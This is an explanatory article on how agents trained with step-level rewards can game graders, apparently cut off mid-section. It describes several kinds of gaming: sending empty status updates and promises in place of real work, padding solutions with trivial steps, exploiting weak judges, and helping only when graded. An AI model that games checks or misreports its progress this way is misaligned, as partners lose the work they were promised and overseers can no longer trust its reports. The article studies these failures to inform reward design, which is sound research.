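# Performative cooperation: how agents game process-based rewards for cooperative conduct

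## What it means to reward cooperative conduct

Performative cooperation is showing the rewarded signs of cooperation without a reliable tendency to cooperate when doing so requires giving something up or when nobody is grading. The problem concerns artificial agents, which are programs that carry out a task through a series of actions, often alongside other agents or people. Today most are built on large language models. Developers can train such agents by rewarding their steps as well as their results, and an agent can produce some of the rewarded steps without doing the work those steps are supposed to accompany.

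Suppose one agent has to clean a set of sales records so that its partner can write an analysis from the resulting file. Over an afternoon, the cleaning agent sends six updates. Each time, it thanks its partner for waiting, apologises for the delay, promises the file within the hour, and ticks the "status shared" box on the project checklist. The partner asks for the file twice but never receives it, and ends the day with nothing to analyse. A manager who skimmed the message log would think the cleaning agent was an attentive colleague, and would have to check the project folder to see that the file was missing.

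### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and feedback. An agent's policy is the rule that sets how likely each possible action is in a given situation. For a language-model agent the model itself is the policy, and an action may be a message, a piece of code or a file transfer. After acting, the agent receives a reward, which is just a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The usual goal is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

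G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

This sum of rewards includes no term for what the designer intended. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a poorly designed reward can lead to behaviour that is optimal under that reward but wrong in practice.

The grader that assigns the reward may be a person, a language model acting as judge, a trained reward model or a fixed rule, and any of these can err. Under an outcome-based reward, the grader scores only the result at the end of an episode, which is one full run of the task. In the shared project, it would find no correct analysis and give both agents zero. Under a process-based reward, the grader scores the steps. Suppose it gives a point for every polite and informative update. The cleaning agent would get six points, while its partner, whose two requests were curt, would get none. Training on those points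 would reinforce the updates but would not improve the handover.

### The donation game

Handing over the file means cleaning records, which takes time and computation that the agent could spend on its own targets. Game theorists reduce this situation to the donation game, in which two players each choose whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

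| | B helps | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B helps, A earns 3 by withholding and 2 by helping. If B withholds, A earns 0 by withholding and −1 by helping. Either way, A earns 1 more by withholding, which is the cost of the help. B faces the same payoffs, so two players who look after only themselves will both withhold and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get by helping each other. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses a three-player version that varies the benefit to others while keeping the private gain from defecting equal to the cost of helping.

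*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) sets out the general form, with a cost c above zero and a benefit b larger than c. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) measures the strength of the dilemma as c/(b − c), which is one half for the numbers above and grows as the cost nears the benefit. When the two are equal, help only moves value from one player to the other, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) notes that no strategy can then make cooperation a best reply.

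Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent language models consistently defect in social dilemmas played once, with or without reasoning switched on. But a self-interested player has the least reason to help in one-shot games, because the other player can't reciprocate in a later round.

A friendly message such as "Happy to help" doesn't change the payoffs of helping or withholding help. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning that sending the message doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone. A bonus for sending it raises the payoffs of helping and withholding by the same amount, so it gives the agent no extra incentive to help.

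### Why designers reward steps anyway

Given all this, it may seem safer to reward the joint result and ignore the conduct. Designers have several reasons not to.

One reason to score individual actions is that results are sparse. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, point out that a full run of a team of agents can take minutes or hours but yields only one reward. If the task is hard and most runs fail, most of those rewards are zero and the agents learn very little. Scores for individual actions give the agents something to learn from even when the whole task fails.

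A team result also doesn't show who contributed. In the shared project, an outcome-based reward gives zero both to the agent that never delivered the file and to the partner that asked for it and waited. Li and colleagues built a system for almost exactly this case. Three agents work in sequence on data-science tasks. The first prepares the data files, the second trains a model on them, and the third turns the model's output into predictions. A separate language model, the "coach", scores every action from 0 to 10 after reading the agent's role, its inputs, the action and the output of any code it ran. If a later agent hits a missing-file error, the coach marks down the agent that should have produced the file. Training on these scores raised the success rate by up to 16.7 percentage points, though on only six held-out tasks. This is direct evidence about teamwork but not about social dilemmas,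 because the agents had a common task and no stated reason to hold anything back. It also shows that a process-based reward need not depend on manners. In the shared project, a grader with access to the error log would have given the cleaning agent low marks, however warm its updates.

Good outcomes can also come from luck. The partner might find an old copy of the sales file in a shared folder and finish the analysis alone, and an outcome-based reward would still reward the cleaning agent even though it didn't help. Coercion can produce good outcomes too. An agent that gets what it needs by threatening to sabotage its partner may deliver the same finished project as one that earned its partner's help, and a grader that looks only at the project cannot tell the two agents apart. According to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the summary of a research agenda, learning to cooperate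 well can be hard to separate from learning to coerce and compete.

### Where process supervision came from

Grading steps took shape in mathematics, where researchers wanted language models to reach right answers by right reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task, using grade-school word problems. One of their models, trained only on whether its final answers were correct, was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly answered 12, after stating that there are "2 days in a day".

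Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning were fairly common. The model trained on final answers and a model trained to imitate full human solutions had similar error rates, with 23.5% and 22.3% of final answers wrong. But among the problems with correct answers, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. The annotators disagreed often enough that the ranges around these figures overlap, though most of the study's other comparisons show a difference in the same direction.

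*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) applied the idea to harder competition problems. The team collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, trained a reward model on them, and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems, well ahead of those of a reward model trained on final answers. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, and step-level supervision again did better. They did not train the problem-solving model against these rewards, so the experiment shows only that step labels improve the selection of finished solutions. It did not test whether rewarding steps makes a model better at solving problems.

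Later work suggests that gap matters. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that step-level reward models are often the better choice for selecting among solutions, but that their advantage is less clear when they are used for training. Training against them may lead to severe reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

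All of this applies to cooperation only by analogy. Uesato and colleagues say that the distinction between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions, and one of their arguments for process-based feedback extends well beyond arithmetic. An assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction could gain by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead score each action on its own, a later change in those preferences adds nothing to the score of the action that caused it. But Uesato and colleagues also expected process and outcome to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. A labeller can also check whether one equation follows from the line above by reading both lines, whereas the message "The file is on its way" looks the same in a log whether or not the file exists.

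### Markers, dispositions and Goodhart's law

A marker is a visible feature of conduct that a grader takes as a sign of cooperation, such as thanks, a promise or a completed step in a protocol. The designer usually wants a cooperative disposition, which is a stable tendency to act for joint benefit across different partners, temptations and levels of observation. No single message can show this disposition. People face the same difficulty with one another, and *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes how they predict a partner's cooperation by inferring the intentions, motives and traits behind the behaviour. Markers are useful as long as they tend to accompany the disposition, as in an ordinary office, where a colleague who sends regular updates probably also delivers the work.

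Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it measured once people start to optimise it. Before training, the number of friendly updates may be a decent proxy for a cooperative disposition. Training then reinforces whatever raises that number, and friendly updates are far easier to produce than clean data. The law also applies to outcome-based rewards, because results are proxies too. Lightman and colleagues warn that models could become misaligned by learning to exploit outcomes, which are an imperfect proxy for good behaviour.

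Cooperation is performative when training has increased the markers of cooperation but left the disposition to cooperate weak or absent. A promise that the agent keeps is not evidence of performative cooperation. It is easier to detect when helping lowers the agent's own payoff, as it does by 1 in the donation game, or when no grader will read the log.

### Incompetence and deception

An agent that fails to deliver a file may be unable to produce it or unwilling to send it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separated these explanations by experiment. Ten copies of the same model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by other copies. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The experiment then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system fulfilled every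 request, so that the agents only had to ask and submit, OpenAI's o3 reached 94.9% of the best possible output. When the system made all the requests and left the agents to answer them, o3 reached 15.2%. The model could evidently do the work, and output fell because it did not pass on information. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14.4% even with every request fulfilled, which looks much more like incompetence.

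The models date from 2025. Agents gave up nothing by helping, so this was not a social dilemma, and nobody trained them on markers, so the result is not a case of performative cooperation. The method is still relevant, and so is one awkward detail. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered 94.6% of the requests it received, which any grader of conduct would have rated highly, but its teams reached only 17.2% once the system issued every request they needed.

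Deception is harder to rule out. It requires an intent to create a false belief, which performative cooperation does not imply. If training has rewarded reassuring updates, an agent may send them because they scored well, without anything in its policy that amounts to a plan to mislead its partner. Transcripts seldom show whether an agent intended to deceive. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), language-model agents exchange messages while playing a game in which option A means defecting and option B means cooperating. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both sides choose B and then defected while its opponent cooperated, which resembles a lie. In another, it described mutual choice of A as cooperation, which resembles confusion about the rules. These are selected exchanges and do not show how often either happens, but they do show that a broken promise and a misunderstanding can look similar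 in a transcript.

### Three kinds of marker

Courtesy covers thanks, apologies, encouragement and a warm tone. Stated intention covers promises, announced plans and proposals to cooperate. Rule-following steps are acts that a protocol or checklist requires, such as acknowledging a request, posting a status or asking for a review. The cleaning agent's log contains all three kinds, sometimes in a single message, such as "Thanks for your patience, you'll have the file within the hour" followed by a tick in the status box.

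Thanks, promises and checklist steps differ in what a grader can check. Thanks don't refer to a later act, so nothing that happens afterwards can show them to be false. If an agent promises to deliver a file within an hour, a grader can wait and look for it. *From Apology to Action* contains both kept and broken promises. In one exchange where the promise was kept, GPT-5.5 expressed a wish to rebuild trust, and both sides then cooperated. A checklist step leaves a record, so it is the easiest for a fixed rule to score, but the record may show only that the agent ticked the box.

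## Why training can favour the appearance of cooperation over the act

The cleaning agent earned six points for its updates and would have earned nothing extra for the file. A small model shows when a grader's reward pulls an agent towards real help and when it pulls towards the empty promise. Helping costs the agent c. The grader pays a bonus B whenever it concludes that the agent helped. It reaches that conclusion with probability d if the agent did help, and with probability f if the agent only promised to. On average, helping earns Bd − c and promising alone earns Bf, so training favours real help only if

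B(d − f) > c.

This condition leaves out the benefit to the partner because the agent's reward doesn't include it. In the donation game, help was worth 3 to the partner, but the inequality would be the same if it were worth 300.

If c = 1, B = 2 and d = 0.9, helping earns 0.8. When the grader credits half of all empty promises (f = 0.5), promising earns 1.0, so training favours the promise. Training favours helping if the grader credits only one in ten (f = 0.1), because promising then earns 0.2. The two earn the same at f = 0.4. Training can also favour the promise if the grader overlooks real help. With f still at 0.1 but d down to 0.5, helping earns nothing and promising earns 0.2. A grader that reads only the messages could easily overlook a file that an agent uploads without comment.

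### Raising the bonus

If f stays fixed, a larger bonus solves the problem, provided the grader credits real help more often than promises. In the table, c = 1 and d = 0.9 throughout.

| Bonus B | Helping earns | Promising earns (f = 0.5) | Help wins if f is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.80 |

But a larger bonus also increases the reward for fooling the grader. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 0.2 to the agent when B is 2, and 1.0 when B is 10. If the designer doubles the bonus to 4 and f then rises to 0.7, promising earns 2.8 and helping earns 2.6, which cancels the gain from the larger bonus. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes a related effect in an economic model of signalling. People in the model differ in how they would naturally act and in how easily they can inflate their actions. As the stakes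 rise, their actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural conduct.

We can expect f to rise because it is an average over the promises the agent sends, and training changes which ones it sends. Suppose the agent starts with an even mix of two messages. The grader credits "Working on it" 20% of the time and "The first 400 records are done, the rest will follow by four" 80% of the time, so f is 0.5. As training makes the second message more common, f moves towards 0.8, even though the grader has not changed.

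Researchers have also observed this outside cooperation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that people's false positive rate in judging a model's answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming after the model was trained on human feedback. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model trained against a weak grader on medical and science questions increasingly exploited that grader's errors. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an exploit that does not resemble persuasion, in which an agent learned to fill its tool calls with strings of complicated code. This led the judge to pass failed attempts until the researchers added another check.

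### Where the cost comes from

The time, computation and progress that an agent loses by helping affect training only if they lower its reward. They may do so through a penalty for each token (the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes), a limit on the number of steps, or a score for the agent's own work. If none of these applies, c is zero, and training favours helping under any grader with d above f.

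In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which helping another agent can reduce the helper's own payoff. Each agent must pick an option without knowing which one is unsafe. Only another agent can find that out, by making a query that lowers its payoff by 0.10 and giving up the chance to earn 0.35 on a question of its own. Helping can therefore leave an agent 0.45 worse off, mostly because it loses progress on its own work.

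Malenfant then varied the price of the query. GPT-5.6 Sol queried 98.9% of the time at a price of 0.15 and 4.4% of the time at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 always queried when the query was free but only 13.3% of the time at 0.40, and its team's success rate fell from 93.3% to zero. This is direct evidence that whether current models help depends on the price. But the models were prompted rather than trained, so the results do not show what training against a grader would have done.

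### What an update reinforces

Policy gradient methods, a common family of training methods, sample several runs and compare each one's reward with an average. They make actions more likely if the run scored above average and less likely if it scored below. Suppose the agent helps half the time and sends empty promises the other half, with B = 2 and f = 0.5. Its average reward is 0.9. A promise that the grader credits earns 2, which is 1.1 above average, while help that the grader credits earns 1, which is only 0.1 above average. Both become more likely, but training reinforces the promise eleven times as strongly.

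The update changes how likely an action is but has no separate access to the reason for it, and this limits what reward can settle. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the value of a policy as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy π gets into that situation and takes that action, with later visits discounted. A situation that never occurs in training has F = 0, so whatever the policy would do there adds nothing.

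If every training step is graded, an agent that always helps and one that helps only when a grader is present will act identically and earn the same reward. That reward therefore cannot favour one over the other. Which one emerges depends on how the model behaved before training and on how its network generalises to new situations.

Leaving some training steps ungraded can make matters worse. If the agent's own work still earns reward on those steps, withholding help saves c = 1 each time, so an agent that helps only when graded earns more than one that always helps. A concealed grader would reward the agent that always helps, as long as the agent that helps only when graded cannot detect it. If nothing distinguishes graded steps from ungraded ones, an agent cannot follow the rule "help when graded".

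Malenfant's game contains a real case of two policies that a reward could not distinguish, this time a reward for results. After an optimiser called GEPA rewrote the instructions of the model Muse Spark 1.1 in light of its scores, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training episodes, the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value, so agents could avoid it without a warning, and a team that guessed well looked just as successful as one whose members informed each other. When Malenfant changed which options were unsafe, success dropped to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another.

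### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. These often occur together but need different remedies.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a developer trains a hundred versions of an agent and keeps those with the highest cooperation scores. Each score is the agent's real helpfulness plus the grader's error, so the winners will tend to be both helpful and lucky. If helpfulness and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an agent that scores 10 points above average will on average be only 5 points more helpful than the typical agent. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random. But selection can backfire if the grader is usually accurate and occasionally makes an enormous mistake. *On Goodhart's law, with an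 application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, the very highest scores are associated with less of what the designer wanted.

*Extremal* Goodhart appears when optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range in which the proxy worked. In ordinary project logs, agents that send three updates a day may deliver more than agents that send one. Training might produce an agent that sends fifty and has no time left to clean records. The designer may have assumed that a curved relationship was linear, or the relationship may change sharply past some threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than simple noise.

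*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a designer intervenes on a marker that does not produce the goal. Conscientious colleagues tend to thank their partners and deliver their files. Conscientiousness causes both, so training an agent to give thanks need not make it deliver more files. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mechanism with answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but rewarding a model for length can make its answers longer without improving them. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct manipulation of the measure as causal Goodhart. In an agent team, this could be as simple as a script that ticks every status box.

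*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party whose goals differ from the designer's. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras and kill them for the reward. Similarly, an agent that earns a bonus for each problem it solves for its partner could leave small faults in the file and fix them later on request. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments probably do not capture this variant, because the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial strategies, and it cautions against extrapolating its results to stronger models.

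A designer can allow for ordinary noise by measuring d and f before training. The other three variants are reasons to measure both again after training.

### Paying for measured work

So far the agent has chosen between helping and promising. Most jobs involve a mixture, and the agent decides how much effort to put into each part. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem for human workers. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would shift teachers' effort from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to teaching the basic skills on the test.

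Their formal result concerns a building contractor who divides time between a measured activity, such as finishing on schedule, and an unmeasured one. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and an hour takes the same effort on either activity. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the unmeasured activity gets no time. Under a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to work those hours and split them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on the schedule pays more than an hour spent elsewhere, so the contractor spends all the time on the schedule and the job becomes worthless. The best contract in this model therefore contains no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

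Holmstrom and Milgrom list courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice among the activities that go unmeasured. A grader reading an agent's message log, by contrast, can see courtesy in the text but may not see careful work on the file. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people will put their effort into whichever activity earns the bonus. They also warn that when individual contributions to a team are hard to assess, rewarding people for their own projects can pull them away from the team's work.

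Giving every action the same reward is roughly the reinforcement learning equivalent of a fixed wage. Training then favours no action over another, so on average the policy doesn't change. A designer who chooses this relies on whatever inclination to help the model already had, much as the homeowner relies on the contractor's willingness to do some work without a bonus.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI training. It uses a number λ, between 0 and 1, for how far an agent's behaviour follows the evaluation rather than the designer's goal. An evaluated part of the job then has the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the part's value to the designer and r is the grader's weight on it. An unevaluated part has only (1 − λ)w.

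Suppose the designer values the file and the updates equally, while the grader scores only the updates and gives them the same weight as the designer does. Let λ be 0.5, and let quality grow with the square root of effort. The updates then have twice the effective weight of the file, so the agent puts four times as much effort into them. It spends a fifth of its effort on the file, whereas the designer would have spent half.

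Wang and Huang conclude that any training method with incomplete evaluation produces this kind of neglect. Their conclusion depends on assuming that all parts of the job draw on a fixed budget and that effort on one part doesn't help the others. Their proposal for estimating λ is useful even if that assumption is wrong, because it compares an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

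An incomplete set of markers would still be safe if raising the score could never reduce real cooperation. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it, but becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first behaviour to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

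Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that at least one policy in the set can have all its action probabilities adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Under those conditions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

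This happens because J(π) is linear in the visit counts F. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some change in F raises one and lowers the other, and in an open set that change can be made small enough to stay inside the set. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't prevent this, because that set also contains an open set.

Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable proxy exists for a finite list of policies, though not that any particular rubric is one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected the proof's conditions to require that the visit counts of the listed policies not all lie on a single line. The promise model with f = 0.1 has just two policies, and helping ranks higher under both the grader and the true goal. If the agent discovers a more convincing promise that the grader credits 70% of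 the time, the new policy earns 1.4 against 0.8 for helping, so the two rankings no longer match.

A language model chooses its words at random, as the theorem's policies do, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can produce only some of the conceivable policies, and these may not contain the open set that the theorem requires. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, since training may never reach the policies that exploit it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition of unhackability is clearly too restrictive, because almost every sensible proxy fails it. For markers of cooperation, the theorem rules out a blanket guarantee against hacking, but experiments must determine how much damage a given marker does.

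### When rewarding markers helps

Some markers are part of how cooperation works. A partner who knows the file will arrive at four can plan the analysis around it, and one whose request has been acknowledged doesn't need to send it again. Rewarding such messages can directly improve the joint result, provided they are true.

Producing the marker may also make the real work easier. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model, the case for rewarding a measured task is stronger when effort on it makes the unmeasured task easier. For instance, an agent has to open a file and look through it to report how many records contain errors, and correcting those errors then takes less additional work than starting from scratch.

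A marker can also be easier to produce sincerely than to fake. Suppose that faking one lowers the agent's payoff by s more than producing it after real help does. Promising alone then earns Bf − s, and the condition for favouring help becomes B(d − f) > c − s. In the unfavourable case above, with B = 2 and f = 0.5, any s greater than 0.2 makes help the better choice. A list of corrected records might meet that standard if the grader checks some of them against the file. Thanks and general promises will not, because they are cheap talk. The same reasoning underlies rewards based on costly signals.

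The most hopeful possibility is that agents rewarded for markers of cooperation learn a habit of cooperating. If an agent's promises and deliveries go together throughout training, it may learn them as a single pattern and keep delivering when nobody is grading. Reward doesn't favour always helping over helping only when graded, but always helping has the advantage that the agent doesn't need to detect a grader. Whether agents generalise this way is an empirical question that the theory above doesn't answer.

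Some current models do help even when it lowers their own payoff. In a version of Malenfant's game with scripted partners, Fable 5 paid for the query in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so benefited the team but lowered its own payoff, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both models had identified the payoffs correctly, and in their stated reasons they sometimes acknowledged the loss but prioritised keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Malenfant did not train these models, so the result cannot show where this willingness came from. The willingness was also fragile, since in the full game, where Fable's partner was not scripted, its query rate fell from 55.6% when the query was free to 5.6% at a price of 0.15.

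## How graders score conduct and where they err

How often a grader gives credit for an empty promise depends on what information it is given and how it scores that information. Researchers have studied two kinds of grader closely. A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately. A language-model judge uses a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria, and determines which criteria the response meets.

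These experiments used mathematics problems and medical and scientific questions, where researchers can check a grader against known answers or stronger judges. The models had no partner to help or let down, so the results apply to cooperation only by analogy.

### How a process reward model scores steps

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the final layer of a mathematics model with one that outputs a single number, then trained it on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. The resulting grader reads the problem and then the solution one step at a time, scoring each step before reading the next.

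A score's meaning depends on how the grader was trained. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) examined two publicly available graders. Skywork estimates, at each step, the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. Qwen is designed to detect the first wrong step. The team used the last step's score as Skywork's reward for a whole solution, and the lowest step score as Qwen's.

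Some graders write out their judgements instead. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model to label each step "correct" or "incorrect" and then give a verdict on the whole solution. Instead of using human annotators to produce the training labels, they had a larger model check each solution 16 times and took the majority label for each step. These labels matched the team's own annotations on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single check. Process graders can also be useful training signals, at least in mathematics. A model trained with the grader's verdict as its reward averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, while one rewarded for matching the known answers averaged 43.9%.

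### Fluent steps and empty steps

Tiwari and colleagues first tested their graders on existing solutions, which were scored from 0 to 1. Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. The graders were less reliable at judging content. Inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered the scores Qwen gave by 0.78 on average, but those Skywork gave by only 0.15. Deleting the question and keeping the solution lowered Qwen's scores by just 0.07. A grader with the same weakness could give a status update a high score without checking whether it answered the partner's question.

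The team then trained a small language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with process scores as its only reward. They report overall rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs differed. When a small version of Skywork did the scoring, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero.

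To find out what Skywork was rewarding, the team reworded the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or about 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it is poor evidence of better reasoning because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

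Rewording had barely affected a larger version of Skywork in the earlier test. The comparison is loose because the versions differ, but it suggests that a grader can appear insensitive to style on ordinary text and still reward the particular style that a model finds during training. The experiment was also severe, because the small model rarely solved these problems and so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A more capable model might have learned some mathematics as well.

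The Skywork grader encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning. With the Qwen grader, the model instead stopped doing mathematics and answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a grader that only penalises mistakes does not lower its score.

Both have counterparts in the shared sales project. An agent could write long, well-organised coordination plans that rely on work it hasn't done. Or it could reply "Happy to work on this together!" to every request. That reply is pleasant and contains no false statement, but it doesn't help the partner get a file.

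### Adding up the steps

Step scores have to become a reward somehow, and the choice of arithmetic affects how easily an agent can game them. One of the rewards that Rahman and colleagues tested combines the share of correct steps with the overall verdict:

r = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y,

where the grader marks k of n steps correct and y is 1 if it accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. A solution in the wrong format gets nothing.

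This formula allows step inflation, which means adding easy steps to raise the score. Suppose a failed attempt has four steps, two of them correct. It scores 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.20. If the agent adds six trivial steps that the grader marks correct, it scores 0.4 × 8/10 = 0.32, although the attempt is no better. The verdict limits the damage, because an accepted solution scores at least 0.6. But if the grader rejects all the attempts at a problem, y is zero for each and their scores differ only in the share of correct steps, so padding can determine which attempt training reinforces. An agent that can't finish cleaning the sales file could similarly raise its score by posting more updates.

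Adding the scores together is worse, because every step with a positive score increases the total. Cheng and colleagues show this in a nine-step response from their own training. The first three steps set out an approach, and the next six did the calculation, with several mistakes. When each step was credited with its return (its own score plus all later ones), the first three received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six calculation steps received negative values. Training on those values makes the model more likely to describe an approach and less likely to carry it out.

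Their alternative is to value the whole response by its worst step:

value = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

One training method values a response by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that lowest score, and later steps get zero. In practice, the method uses a smoother version that gives low scores most of the weight. On one nine-step response, this version lowered the probability of every step, and of the first wrong step most of all. In experiments, training on sums collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum matched the performance of rewards for correct answers in about 30% as many training steps.

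The minimum of the step scores is harder to game than the sum because extra steps can never raise it. If a grader gives three friendly updates 0.9 each and a botched handover −0.7, the sum is 2.0. A fourth update would raise the sum to 2.9, but the minimum would stay at −0.7. However, the agent can still raise the minimum to 0.9 by skipping the handover, which leaves only the updates to be scored.

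The model trained against Qwen did much the same thing. It ended up writing a single empty sentence, even though Tiwari and colleagues were already using the minimum in that run. Cheng and colleagues also observed hacking through responses with one step or none. They got their best model by supplementing the process scores with 10% verifiable rewards, which depend on whether the final answer matches a known one. But long, repetitive responses that the answer check marked correct could still make training collapse within five updates.

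### How a judge checks a rubric

A rubric lets a designer specify which conduct should be scored. The simplest version in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) computes the reward as a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria. A judge can apply a rubric to each step or to a complete response. The experiments below graded complete responses, another difference from scoring an agent's conduct as it works.

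*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sets out a common procedure. The judge receives the prompt, the response and all the criteria at once. For each criterion, it writes a short explanation and returns true or false. A program then calculates the reward:

R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|.

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers desirable features, which have positive weights, and the second covers faults, which have negative weights and earn credit when absent. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1.

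A rubric for the cleaning agent might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the partner's requests | +2 | Yes |
| Gives a delivery time | +2 | Yes |
| Hands over the cleaned records | +4 | No |
| Reports work as finished when it isn't | −2 | No |

The agent gets 2 + 2 for its messages and another 2 for not claiming to have finished, so R is 6/10, or 0.6. Two errors could raise R to 1.0 even though the agent hasn't sent the file. The judge might mistake "you'll have the file within the hour" for a handover and award the missing 4 points. Or the designer might have left out the handover criterion, and then the agent would score 6 out of 6 even if the judge made no mistakes. A better judge would prevent only the first error.

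### What a weak judge reinforces

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured both problems. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran each training twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

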